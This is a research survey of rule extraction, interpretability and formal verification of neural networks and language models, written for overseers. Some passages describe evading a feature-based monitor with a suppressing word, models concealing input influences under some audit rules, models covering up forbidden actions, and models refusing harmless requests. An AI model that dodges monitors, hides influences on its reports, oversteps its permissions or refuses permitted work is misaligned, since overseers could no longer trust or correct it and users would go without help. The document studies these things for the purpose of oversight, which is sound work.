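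| Two-place predicates | Variables | Possible conditions | Conditions in the rule | Possible bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 160 | 4 | 26 million |
| 20 | 4 | 320 | 4 | 429 million |
| 10 | 6 | 360 | 4 | 688 million |
| 10 | 4 | 160 | 5 | 820 million |

These counts are for single rules. A hypothesis made of two of the 26 million could be any of about 3.5 × 10^14 pairs.

Many of the candidates are duplicates. Cropper and colleagues illustrate this with Zendo, a game in which players guess a secret rule about structures built from pieces. The rule "there is a small blue piece" can take either of these forms:

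zendo(A) IF piece(A, B) AND size(B, C) AND blue(B) AND small(C)

zendo(A) IF piece(A, C) AND size(C, B) AND blue(C) AND small(B)

Only the names of B and C differ. A rule with five variables that appear only in its body can have up to 120 such copies. Cropper and colleagues prove that recognising copies is at least as hard as deciding whether two networks of points and lines have the same structure, which is too slow to do throughout a search. They use a faster test based on alphabetical order. If a condition skips a variable, as piece(A, C) skips B, an earlier condition in that order must contain the skipped variable. The first Zendo rule passes this test and the second fails. Every rule has at least one version that passes, so the test never loses a solution, although it lets some duplicates through. Adding the test to Popper cut solving time in one case from over an hour to 17 seconds.

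Most ILP systems that use solvers also cannot learn rules with many conditions, as Cropper and colleagues point out, because they list every possible rule in advance and use the solver to choose among them. Popper does not build such a list.

A faster search does not remove the growth in the table, and recent attempts to describe trained networks still use small vocabularies and short rules. The most demanding single searches that Fossemò and colleagues report took an average of about 43 hours, with 157 examples, 15 features and at most five rules. Inductive logic programming in this form is far from able to handle a network with thousands of inputs, unless something else first reduces those inputs to a few predicates.

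### Rules for what a network prefers and does

Fossemò and colleagues surveyed 54 people about Italian recipes and trained a small network for each person. Each network takes two recipes and predicts either which one the person prefers or that the preference is uncertain. On average, the networks were right 82.7% of the time. For the ten people with the most accurate networks, ILASP then learned rules from the networks' answers to random pairs of recipes.

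Each rule raises or lowers a recipe's penalty score at some level of priority. The recipe with the lower score at the highest priority is preferred, and lower priorities only break ties. In one learned set of rules, dairy products in a first course count most heavily against a recipe, followed by stewing. After that, difficulty, meat and vegetables count in its favour, in that order.

| Pairs used for learning | Fidelity with all features | Time | Fidelity with 15 features | Time |
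|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 66.6% | 72 seconds | 68.2% | 64 seconds |
| 105 | 71.6% | 1.7 hours | 73.7% | 16 minutes |
| 190 | 65.0% | 6.2 hours | 65.8% | 1.9 hours |

Using principal component analysis, a statistical method, to choose the 15 features saved time and slightly improved fidelity. The drop at 190 pairs was probably due to chance in the sampling, because those pairs were less like the networks' training data.

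Fossemò and colleagues' figures are too low to support their conclusion that ILP can make such a network transparent as a whole. Even the best rules disagreed with the network on more than a quarter of the pairs. Precision and recall measured against the network's answers were between 35% and 49% in all the tests of this kind. If these are averages over the three possible answers, a surrogate that always gave the same answer would have a recall of 33%. The limit of five rules may be part of the reason. When all the features were used with 105 or 190 pairs, every rule set reached that limit. Raising it would have made learning much slower, because the running time grew exponentially with the number of rules allowed.

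Explanations of single decisions scored much higher. For each of 100 pairs, the experimenters made altered copies, ran the network on them and learned rules from its answers. Fidelity rose from about 65% with large alterations to 98% with tiny ones. However, they tested each rule set only on the original pair, so 98% fidelity means that the rules nearly always matched the network's answer for the decision they explained. It doesn't show how far from that pair the rules still hold. Tiny alterations also make the task very easy, because the network can give over 90% of the copies the same answer, and one rule is then usually enough. ILASP returned no rules for 5 to 10% of the pairs, and the averages exclude these.

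The 43-hour searches were part of a different experiment, in which ILASP learned directly from people's answers. The resulting rules were right 77.5% of the time. Replacing the ten networks with these rules would lower accuracy, since those networks were the most accurate of a group that averaged 82.7%.

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, apply ILASP to agents that choose a series of actions. Reinforcement learning trains such an agent by rewarding good results. The experimenters recorded what an agent did in each situation, translated the situations into predicates, and had ILASP look for the shortest rules that gave the recorded action and no other. They used three simulated environments:

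- In Intersection, a car crosses a junction among other vehicles and can slow down, speed up or keep its speed.
- In RWARE, two robots work together to deliver requested shelves in a warehouse.
- In Simple Adversary, two agents guard a target, and a third tries to reach it without knowing which of two landmarks it is.

One of the warehouse rules tells a robot to go forward if it is carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf at most one cell to the north. Veronese and colleagues propose four measures for such rules:

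| Measure | How to compute it |
|---|---|
| Activation rate | Of the times the agent took an action, the share in which the rules also gave that action |
| Feature coverage | Of all the conditions in the rules, the share that use a given feature |
| Syntactic distance | For each action, 1 − (rule bodies in both rule sets ÷ distinct rule bodies in either set) |
| Semantic distance | In each situation, 1 − (actions that both rule sets give ÷ actions that either set gives), averaged over situations |

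In the warehouse, the activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Most of the increase came from loading or unloading a shelf, while the rates for moving and turning hardly changed. The rules for loading also generalized best to larger warehouses. In the junction, slowing down and speeding up had high activation rates, and keeping the same speed had a lower one, perhaps because the car kept its speed in many different circumstances. The adversary's rates for moving up and down fell to zero. The two landmarks were often nearly level with each other, and by then the adversary rarely moved in those directions.

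The distances show how agents' rules differ and change during training, which total reward cannot. The rules for the two warehouse robots kept different wording throughout training, but increasingly gave the same actions. The two guards had the same goal, yet their rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's, probably because each guard covered a different landmark. In both environments, the rules kept changing after the rewards levelled off, so an overseer who watched only the rewards would have thought that training had settled.

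All this depends on rules that describe the agents rather poorly. At an activation rate of 30%, the rules miss at least 70% of what the warehouse robots did. The activation rate also ignores false alarms, so a rule that predicted "go forward" in every situation would score perfectly for that action but be useless as a description. ILASP is designed to avoid predicting actions that the agent did not take, but the activation rate does not measure whether it succeeds. An overseer would also want to know how often the agent took an action when the rules predicted it. Low fidelity also makes changes in semantic distance hard to interpret, since the rules can change when the agent has not.

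### Rules for what activates a unit

ILP can also describe what happens inside a network. Concept induction is a close relative that uses description logic, a language for defining classes of things, such as images with a coarse texture. It searches for a class that contains the positive examples it is given and excludes the negative ones.

Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, use it on convolutional networks that classify pictures of crops, weeds and flowers. Earlier work had shown that some of these networks could do this from tiny patches consisting mostly of background. On one dataset with two classes, they were right on about 91% of the patches. Dalal and colleagues wanted to know which visual properties of the patches activate the networks' units. For each unit they proceeded as follows:

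1. They computed measurements of each patch, such as the strength of its edges, and sorted the values into ranges. These ranges served as the predicates.
2. They took as positive examples the patches that activated the unit to at least 80% of its maximum, and as negative examples those that activated it weakly, at up to 20%.
3. A program called DL-Learner searched for up to 60 seconds for a class that separated the two groups.
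4. They tested the best class on patches that the search had not used. It passed if the patches in the class activated the unit more strongly, by a statistically significant and at least medium-sized difference.

The study covered five datasets, four network designs, three depths and five patch positions, which gave 105,000 combinations of a unit and a family of measurements. DL-Learner found a class for 77,027 of them. Of these classes, 48,013 were suitable for testing and 13,164 passed, which is 27.4% of those tested but only 12.5% of all combinations.

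The threshold for a pass is also fairly low. At the smallest difference that counts, a patch from the class activates the unit more strongly than a patch from outside it about two times in three (ignoring ties), so a pass shows a tendency and does not define what the unit detects.

The pass rate was 40.2% in the middle layers, 26.9% in later layers and 12.0% in the deepest layers. The choice of measurements may explain part of this decline. A language model chose which families of measurements to try at each depth, and it tried the two most successful, edges and one kind of texture, only in the middle layers. But the pass rate for one family tested at all three depths also fell, from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%, so the choice of measurements probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Deep layers tend to respond to more abstract features, which measurements of edges and texture may be unable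 to describe.

The results do not provide a way to detect reliance on backgrounds. The pass rate was highest, at 40.5%, on a dataset where the networks relied on background only moderately, and lowest, at 19.2%, on one where they relied on it heavily. Dalal and colleagues also did not change the units or the patches to test whether the properties they found affect the network's decisions. An overseer could use the classes to choose which properties to alter in such an experiment.

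### Who supplies the predicates?

The main objection to ILP is that its rules can use only the predicates someone supplies. This may have limited the warehouse study, whose predicates describe what a robot is carrying and where the shelves, goals and other robot are, but not which way the robot is facing. If "north" and "east" are compass directions, no rule can depend on where moving forward would take the robot. Veronese and colleagues attribute the low activation rates for moving and turning to the many ways robots can combine these actions, but a missing predicate for heading would also explain them. It would also fit the higher rates in Simple Adversary, where agents have no heading and move directly up, down, left or right.

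An overseer can calculate how far the available predicates limit the fidelity of learned rules. Suppose the predicates describe 40 requests to change a file identically, and the network allows 35 of them and refuses 5. Any set of rules must treat all 40 alike, so it will disagree with the network at least 5 times. Adding up these unavoidable disagreements over all the descriptions gives the maximum fidelity that rules using these predicates could reach on those requests. If the learned rules reach 74% and the maximum is 75%, a better search will not help much and the overseer needs new predicates. If the maximum is 99%, the predicates are adequate and the problem is the search or the limits on rule length.

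Predicate invention only partly answers the objection. An invented predicate such as "parent" combines predicates that the learner already has, which shortens rules and can help the search find them. But predicate invention cannot supply a robot's heading if the background knowledge contains nothing about headings. The image system of Gao and colleagues goes further because it builds its groups from the images themselves, but it relies on one neural network to represent the images and another to describe the results.

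Language models are a more promising source of new predicates. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a loop in which a language model proposes predicates and rules, a logic system tests whether they are consistent and explain the examples, and the model revises any that fail. *ADVENT* (2026) is one attempt to automate predicate invention for ILP with a language model. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* says that solving predicate invention with language models is a research programme, not a completed result. It also warns that a logical test cannot show that a new predicate corresponds to anything real.

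Predicate names are a separate risk, as are the names given to kernels in image networks. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* uses a language model to name unnamed predicates based on the rules in which they occur. If the model named a predicate "authorised" when it meant only that two people work in the same department, a reader would think the system checks permissions.

The objection is serious for distilling, because a network may rely on something that nobody thought to include, and the rules will then omit it or describe it through something correlated with it. The objection matters much less when the overseer wants to enforce a requirement about who may change whose files, because the requirement already contains the only terms the rule needs, "instructs" and "owner". The rule still needs accurate facts. If the company's records name the wrong owner, a correct rule will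 let an agent change somebody else's file.

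## Can rules describe what a language model does?

Learning rules about a network requires predicates, and a language model has no obvious ones, because its input can be any text and its activations are unlabeled. Some researchers use patterns in the model's activations as predicates and write rules about how these patterns switch one another on and off. Others ask the model to state the rules it follows, then test whether its answers match them.

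### Attention and features

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and keeps a list of activations for each. Its feed-forward layers process each token separately, while its attention layers carry information from one token to another. Each attention layer contains several attention heads. For the current token, a head divides its attention among all the tokens so far, in shares that sum to 1. It then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their shares.

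A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a list of activations as a weighted sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. One feature might be active on the names of Canadian cities. To find out what a feature means, people usually read the passages that activate it most strongly. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, call this method subjective and often inaccurate. They instead work out rules from the network's weights, as older decompositional methods did for much smaller networks.

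### Three kinds of attention rule

The method needs one set of features for the activations that enter an attention layer and another for the output of a single head. Writing the head's calculation in terms of the incoming features gives this sum for each output feature:

activation of the output feature = sum, over all tokens so far and all incoming features k, of (share of attention on the token) × (activation of k at that token) × (value score of k)

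A negative total counts as zero. The shares of attention also depend on the incoming features:

share of attention on a token is proportional to exp( sum, over all pairs of features q and k, of (activation of q at the current token) × (activation of k at the other token) × (attention score of q and k) )

The value score measures how much feature k raises or lowers the output feature. The attention score measures how strongly feature q at the current token draws attention to feature k at another token. Both depend only on the weights, so they are the same for every text.

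When both scores are positive, the pair gives a skip-gram rule, so called because other words can stand between the two tokens. One feature in the first layer of the language model GPT-2 small follows this rule:

IF "If" occurs earlier AND the current token is "then" THEN the feature is active

An absence rule describes what keeps a feature off. Another first-layer feature is active at the end of web addresses, where "com" follows "://", unless "twitter" also occurs:

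IF "://" occurs earlier AND the current token is "com" AND NOT "twitter" occurs earlier THEN the feature is active

The value score is 0.119 for "://" and −0.007 for "twitter", so "twitter" barely lowers the feature directly. But "twitter" receives more attention from "com" than "://" does, and the attention shares add up to 1. Suppose "://" receives 60% of the attention in an ordinary address, but only 25% when "twitter" receives 50%. If both features have an activation of 1, the sum drops from 0.071 to 0.026, almost entirely because "://" receives less attention.

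Counting rules depend on how often something occurs. An attention head can count by dividing its attention between a word and the marker at the start of the text. If the marker attracts nine times as much attention as one copy of the word, one copy gets 10% of the attention, two get 18% and three get 25%. A feature with a cut-off at 20% would then be active only when the word occurs at least three times. Friedman and colleagues found a few counting rules in GPT-2 small, including a first-layer feature that tends to be more active when "games" occurs several times.

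### An easy test on a small model

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Friedman and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on the output of each head, and sampled 100 features per head. For each feature, they collected the 100 stretches of text that activated it most strongly and 100 random stretches on which it was inactive, though their appendix gives 150 of each. They tested whether skip-gram rules could separate the active cases from the inactive ones.

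The dictionary of incoming features has 24,576 entries, which makes about 604 million possible pairs. For each output feature, the method keeps the 100 incoming features with the highest value scores, and for each of these, the 100 current-token features that attend to it most. This leaves 10,000 pairs, which can be ranked by multiplying the two scores or by measuring how sensitive the output feature is to each pair on some training examples. The second ranking identified more of the cases where the output feature was active, and did so with fewer pairs, but it produced more false positives.

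Friedman and colleagues conclude that about 100 skip-gram rules describe most features well. Features in later layers needed more rules, and even then the rules described them less well. At 100 rules per feature, a complete description of the attention heads in even this small model would contain about 29 million rules, so only a program could search it.

The test is easy. Half the examples are active, so a rule that always predicted "active" would find all the active cases and be right half the time. The active cases are also the strongest ones, and the inactive cases are random text that rarely resembles them. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this makes false alarms hard to detect. Suppose a rule finds every active case but also fires on 1% of inactive text. In a test with 100 cases of each kind, about 99% of its "active" predictions would be correct. In ordinary text, if the feature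 is active on one token in a thousand, about 9% would be correct.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several popular methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard statistical analysis showed signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An obvious control for attention rules would be to extract them from an untrained copy of GPT-2 small and compare the scores, but Friedman and colleagues do not report this comparison.

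The rules also leave out the feed-forward layers. In the first layer, each incoming feature corresponds to particular tokens, so a person can read the rules directly. But in later layers, the incoming features are products of earlier attention and feed-forward layers. An overseer would learn from the rules when an output feature switches on, but not how it affects the text the model writes.

Recent work on feed-forward layers is encouraging. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the units in these layers are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely. In one of its results, as summarised in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), removing the weakest 92% of unit activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. The same commentary notes that nobody knows whether the techniques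 work on the leading laboratories' models, whose designs are not public. The unit descriptions are in ordinary language, so someone would have to turn them into testable conditions before combining them with attention rules.

Researchers also disagree about which building blocks such rules should use. Cammarata argues that researchers should study a network's own units instead of first training a sparse autoencoder. Friedman and colleagues accept that the features they used may not be the best for writing rules.

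### What switches a feature off

Friedman and colleagues give three figures for how common absence rules are, each apparently for a different set of features. Over a fourth of all first-layer features have such a rule. Among features that follow skip-gram rules, the share is over a third in the first layer and a majority across all layers. According to the appendix, absence rules become more common in later layers, which would explain the higher figure for the whole model.

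For each feature, the appendix takes the strongest pair, such as "://" and "com", and looks for a distractor, meaning another incoming feature that attracts more attention from "com" and has a negative value score. This test uses only the weights, so it counts distractors that hardly ever occur in the same text as the pair. It also considers only the strongest pair, so it misses some distractors that matter.

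Two further checks suggest that the distractors have a real effect. Between 5% and 25% of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule also contained its distractor, and the output feature was less active in those examples on average. For first-layer features, the experimenters put up to four copies of a word that triggers the distractor at the front of matching texts, and the output feature became less active with each added copy.

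For an overseer, absence rules matter more than their frequency in ordinary text suggests. Suppose a language model screens requests to delete files, and the overseer finds a feature that is active when somebody asks to delete another person's file. The hundred strongest examples all fit, so the overseer connects an alarm to the feature. If the word "backup" suppresses it, a request to delete Ben's backup files will not set off the alarm. Reading more of the strongest examples would not reveal this, because nothing suppressed the feature in them. The overseer would have to look for distractors in the weights, or insert words into known examples and watch for a drop in the feature's activation. An attacker who can query the system could find the word by trial and error.

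### Testing the rules a model states

Rules about a model's behaviour avoid the difficulties of looking inside it. The simplest way to get such rules is to ask the model for them. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, asked four language models to state their safety rules for 45 categories of potentially harmful request, then tested whether the models followed those rules. The models were GPT-4.1 and o4-mini from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.1, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024 or 2025.

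For each category, Mittal asked about the model's default response, when it refuses, when it complies and whether the framing of a request makes a difference, and then asked for the policy in one sentence. DeepSeek-V3.1 sorted the answers into four types:

- An absolute rule is to refuse every request in the category.
- A conditional rule is to refuse unless a stated condition holds, such as an educational purpose.
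- An adaptive rule also makes exceptions for framing, such as a request presented as fiction.
- An opaque answer contains no rule that anyone could test.

The models then answered test prompts in fresh conversations, without seeing the rules they had stated. The consistency score is the share of scored prompts on which a model did what its rule predicted, averaged over categories. The number of categories is in brackets:

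| Model | Absolute | Conditional | Adaptive | Opaque | Overall consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.4% (9) | 31.7% (4) | 63.6% (32) | (0) | 54.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.4% (34) | 11.9% (4) | 54.3% (7) | (0) | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.4% (36) | 18.0% (5) | 61.1% (4) | (0) | 24.5% |
| o4-mini | 77.7% (20) | 78.4% (9) | 100% (3) | (13) | 80.0% |

This score is a form of fidelity, with the model's stated rules as the surrogate. By that measure, the stated rules of three of the four models described their behavior poorly. The rules also differed widely between models, with all four receiving the same rule type in only 5 of the 45 categories. Models with the same stated rule followed it to different degrees. For advice on poisoning animals, the stated rule for all four models was to refuse every request, but consistency ranged from 21% to 72%.

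However, the score has a serious weakness, because all 14,072 violations came from a set of harmful prompts for which the absolute, conditional and adaptive rules all predict refusal. A model that refused everything would score 100% on that set, whatever rule it had stated. This helps explain the result for o4-mini, which also refused every prompt that Mittal scored from OR-Bench, a benchmark of mostly harmless requests that look dangerous. Some of these refusals may have come from the hosting company's filter, because the audit counted any prompt the filter blocked as refused. The differences between rule types are also hard to interpret. Since all three types predict refusal, the differences may only show that a model refuses more often in some categories than in others.

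GPT-4.1 refused 67% of the original harmful prompts but only 23% of versions reworded with slang, misspellings, other languages and similar changes. For DeepSeek-V3.1, refusals fell from 66% to 14%. Each original had 20 reworded versions, so the reworded versions dominate the consistency scores. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because a program labelled most of the answers by searching for 48 refusal phrases, and it could count a refusal in different words as compliance.

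A mismatch between rule and behaviour also doesn't show which of them is wrong. DeepSeek-V3.1's stated rule was to refuse all requests for religious proselytizing, but it wrote a Facebook post promoting Hinduism when asked. Most people would consider that request harmless and the rule much too broad. GPT-4.1's stated rule was to refuse all instructions for burglary, and the audit recorded a violation when it advised someone on how to claim part of a neighbour's yard. That request may be dishonest, but it isn't about burglary. An overseer using such an audit would need to read a sample of the violations before deciding whether to retrain the model or correct the rule.

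The test prompts should include some that meet the stated exceptions. If a model's stated rule allows it to discuss lock-picking for educational purposes, auditors should check that it discusses the subject with a locksmith's student and refuses someone who wants to enter a neighbour's house. A model that refused both would lose points.

### When honest reports cost more than silence

Mittal leaves o4-mini's 13 opaque answers out of the consistency score. Counting them as failures would lower the model's overall score from 80.0% to 56.8%. The true number of opaque answers may be higher, since a second judge, GPT-4o, classified another 13 of o4-mini's rules as opaque. An audit that tests only what a model discloses makes vague answers look better than they should.

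Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, work out the incentive mathematically. In their setting, a model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A checker changes one part several times and measures how often the answer changes. The expected penalty for each part is:

(probability of a check) × [ (reported influence − true influence)² + noise ]

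The noise comes from estimating the true influence with only a few trials. If the true influence is 0.5 and each check uses three trials, the noise is about 0.083. If the checker tests only the parts a model reports as important, an honest report of 0.5 receives an average penalty of 0.083, while a report of 0 avoids the check and receives no penalty. If the checker instead tests each part with a fixed probability of 20%, the average penalty is 0.017 for the honest report and 0.067 for a report of 0.

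Reserving a share of the checks for parts chosen without regard to the report is enough to make an honest report better for the model than reporting nothing as important. Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial language models by telling them the payoffs. Almost every time, the models switched between concealing influences and reporting them truthfully depending on how the checks worked. This does not show that models conceal influences when nobody mentions payoffs, but training that rewards a high audit score could create the same incentive. For stated safety rules, the remedy would be to reserve some tests for every category, including those where the model declined to state a rule.

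### Rules behind the training labels

Developers can also apply rules to the data that shape a model's behaviour. In one common kind of training, a person or another model records which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and developers use these preference labels to teach the model which answers to favour. If a language model makes the comparisons, it may leave no usable record of why it preferred an answer.

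Lyu and Rahmani (2026), in *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, split the judgement into parts. A language model first fills in a form about the prompt and the answer. The form has one entry for the topic and nine yes-or-no entries, such as whether the prompt asks for step-by-step instructions and whether the answer is a refusal. Eight handwritten rules turn these entries into a verdict. One of them is:

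IF the topic is sensitive AND the prompt asks for a method or steps AND the answer refuses THEN the refusal is justified

A fixed ranking of the verdicts determines which answer is better, with helpful compliance at the top and harmful compliance at the bottom. Anyone can recompute the label from the stored form without running the language model again. Lyu and Rahmani did this for all 465 labels in their dataset. A solver confirmed that no two rules can give conflicting verdicts on the same form. The form allows 5,120 combinations of entries, and no rule covers 476 of them.

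The entries may still be wrong. Suppose a student asks about the history of chemical weapons. The topic is sensitive, but the question has a historical framing and doesn't ask for instructions, so the rules rank a helpful answer above a refusal. If the language model wrongly records a request for instructions, that one entry causes the rules to label the helpful answer as harmful compliance and the refusal as justified, even though every rule works correctly.

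Such errors were common. The language model matched the most frequent answer among six human raters every time on fictional framing, but only 76.4% of the time on step-by-step instructions. In all 43 of its errors on that entry, it reported a request for steps where the raters' consensus found none. It also wrote messages of refusal or support instead of filling in the form for 8 of the 22 prompts marked as harmful and concerning self-harm. The method therefore had gaps in one of the categories where an overseer would most want a record.

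Lyu and Rahmani then trained a 12-billion-parameter model on the 465 labels. Its refusal rate on harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones fell from 45.2% to 40.8%, and on toxic prompts from 86.1% to 85.0%. In a separate comparison on 443 of the pairs, labels from the same language model judging the pairs directly led to 5.1 percentage points more refusals of harmless prompts than the rule-based labels did, with no detectable difference on toxic prompts. Because the pairs were selected with the rule-based method, this comparison does not show which method is better in general.

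The rules generated the training labels, so they reproduce them exactly. They do not describe the trained model, which still refuses about two in five harmless prompts in the benchmark. An overseer can use the records to trace a bad label to a wrong entry or a bad rule, but must test the model separately. Lyu and Rahmani did not study whether people find more errors with the records than without them.

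### From complete explanations to readable activations

Attention rules are part of a larger programme to explain a network by breaking it into understandable parts. Two leading groups have moved away from the most ambitious version of that programme. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind had turned by December 2025 from reverse-engineering whole networks to problems whose solution would directly help with safety. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar change at Anthropic, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved hard to achieve.

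Lindsey's reasons include the needs of current safety work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Investigators also need to find out why models have broken into real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. A long list of rules about attention heads would be slow to produce and might not explain this behavior.

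Translating internal activity into text has proved easier. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consist of two copies of a language model. One learns to describe a list of activations in text, and the other learns to rebuild the activations from that description. Training rewards close reconstruction but does not directly reward descriptions that are readable or true. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model's activations sometimes represented the situation as a test when its written output did not mention this. Other methods supported these findings. In a separate benchmark, AI agents with access to such descriptions were better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model.

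According to Lindsey, translation tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. Even an accurate translation covers only one moment in one conversation. It might show that a model had represented a file as somebody else's before allowing its deletion. It would not show which other requests the model would handle the same way, whereas a general rule could.

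Translations might help find such a rule. An overseer could collect a few thousand deletion requests, translate the model's activations for each, and record whether the description mentions the file's owner, an urgent deadline or a test. A rule learner could then use these records as predicates and the model's decisions as examples. The overseer could easily measure the rules' fidelity on further requests, but their wording would be only as trustworthy as the translations.

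## If a safety property is proved of the extracted rules, does it hold for the network?

Once an overseer has extracted a tree or rule set from a network, a program can check the extracted rules against a requirement. This is usually a model checker, which exhaustively tests whether a formal model satisfies a stated property. A successful check proves that the extracted rules have the property. Whether the network also has it depends on what the network does wherever it disagrees with the rules.

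### Why check a tree instead of the network?

A program can turn each path through a decision tree into a logical formula, add formulas for how the environment responds, and pass them all to a solver. A tree with 31 nodes has 16 paths. A network of ReLU units computes a different linear function for each combination of units that are on and off. With 300 units there are up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90, although many never occur. Verifying such networks is NP-hard.

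*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) compares how long it takes to verify a decision tree and a neural network that play Pong. The task was to measure how far the game state could shift before the controller chose a different action. For a 769-node tree, this took under 3 seconds for each of five states. For a separately trained network, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes for four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

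### How VIPER collects its training states

A tree that learns only from recordings of a network has a weakness. After its first mistake, it may reach situations that the network always avoided, and it has no examples of what to do there. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm, VIPER, deals with this by letting the tree choose the states. It repeats four steps:

1. The latest tree plays several games. In the first round, the network plays instead.
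2. VIPER records every state in these games, together with the action the network would choose there, and adds them to the records from earlier rounds.
3. It draws a training sample from all the records, in which critical states appear more often.
4. It trains a new tree on the sample.

After a set number of rounds, VIPER returns the tree that performed best. The weight of a state in step 3 is

(expected reward if the network acts) − (expected reward after the worst possible action)

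If the network predicts 10 points from some state and 9 after the worst action there, the weight is 1. If the worst action loses all 10 points, the weight is 10, and the state appears ten times as often. On Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score, while DAGGER, the older algorithm it builds on, needed 7,967. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees are still larger than their performance requires.

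These weights depend on the reward, so if training never penalized deleting somebody else's file, VIPER would give such cases no extra weight. To make the tree accurate in those cases, an overseer would have to replace the reward with a penalty for breaking the requirement.

Bastani and colleagues then proved a property of a tree for a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The network had 600 neurons, according to their poster. The tree had 31 nodes, and both played perfectly in tests. The solver Z3 searched for a way the ball could start in the upper half of the screen, moving down, and get past the paddle. It found one in under 5 seconds. When the ball starts near the edge, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. They repaired the tree by adding a test at the top that selects a safer action in that situation, and Z3 proved that the repaired tree never loses. Making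 the paddle slightly longer also worked.

The network did not lose from the position that Z3 had found, so that fault was in the tree alone. Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other losing positions. They repaired the tree by deliberately making it differ from the network in the part of the game where the tree had failed. The proof applies only to the tree. It is a strong reason to let the tree play, but it is no evidence that the network never loses.

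### Turning drone networks into a checkable model

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, apply the idea to teams of simulated drones. In the main experiment, five drones have up to 200 steps to reach three fixed targets on a grid of 20 by 20 cells. At each step, every drone moves one cell or stays put, and sends one of 128 possible messages to the drones within range. The study has four stages:

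1. Features: each drone observes 14 numbers, such as its position and velocity. Farooq and Iqbal designed 50 features for the trees to use, including the distance to the nearest target and the messages from other drones.
2. Trees: a standard tree learner imitated each drone's network, using 100,000 decisions from 1,000 episodes. At a depth of 15, each tree had about 1,800 internal nodes.
3. Translation: a program rewrote the trees for PRISM, a model checker that computes probabilities. PRISM's version uses only whole numbers, so a test such as "distance at most 3.5" became "squared distance at most 12". At each leaf, the model usually takes the tree's action but sometimes a random other one. The average probability of the tree's action is 0.94.
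4. Checking: a model of the whole team grows exponentially with its size, so PRISM checked the drones in pairs. Farooq and Iqbal added up the collision probabilities of all the pairs. The sum cannot be lower than the true probability of any collision, provided that the figure for each pair is right. The other drones in each pair's model follow movement patterns estimated from 1,000 further episodes.

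On 20,000 new decisions, the trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. Trees that used only the 14 raw numbers reached 78.2%. Adding spatial features raised this to 89.4%, and communication features to 94.7%. The choice of predicates, which limited the rules for warehouse robots, also made a large difference here. Farooq and Iqbal describe a single round of data collection, without VIPER's step of collecting states that the tree reaches through its own actions.

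The model satisfied 16 of 18 properties, including all five about safety. The probability of a collision during an episode was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The two failures concerned performance. The drones reached all the targets within 200 steps in 43.8% of cases (the requirement was 50%) and divided up their roles in 68.8% (the requirement was 75%). The check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

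### What PRISM computed and what simulation sampled

PRISM's calculation is exhaustive, but it applies to a model that differs from the real team in several ways. The trees disagree with the networks on 2.1% of decisions, the model adds random actions, and estimated patterns stand in for the other drones. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge that they verify an abstraction and do not claim a provable upper limit on risk. To find out whether the results hold for the networks, they simulated 10,000 episodes with the networks in control:

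| Property | Tree model | Networks | Difference (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any collision | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | ±0.09 |
| Leaving the grid | 2.1% | 1.8% | 0.3 | ±0.26 |
| Drones always keep their distance | 97.2% | 97.8% | 0.6 | ±0.29 |
| At least one target reached | 97.8% | 98.4% | 0.6 | ±0.25 |
| All targets reached | 43.8% | 48.2% | 4.4 | ±0.98 |
| Coordinated capture | 82.4% | 86.1% | 3.7 | ±0.68 |

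The networks did slightly better than the model on all six properties. All three safety differences are larger than their margins, and the one for keeping distance is about twice its margin, although Farooq and Iqbal describe the differences as within the margins. The model and the networks therefore probably differ. The comparison leaves out two of the five safety properties, which concern deadlock and staying in contact.

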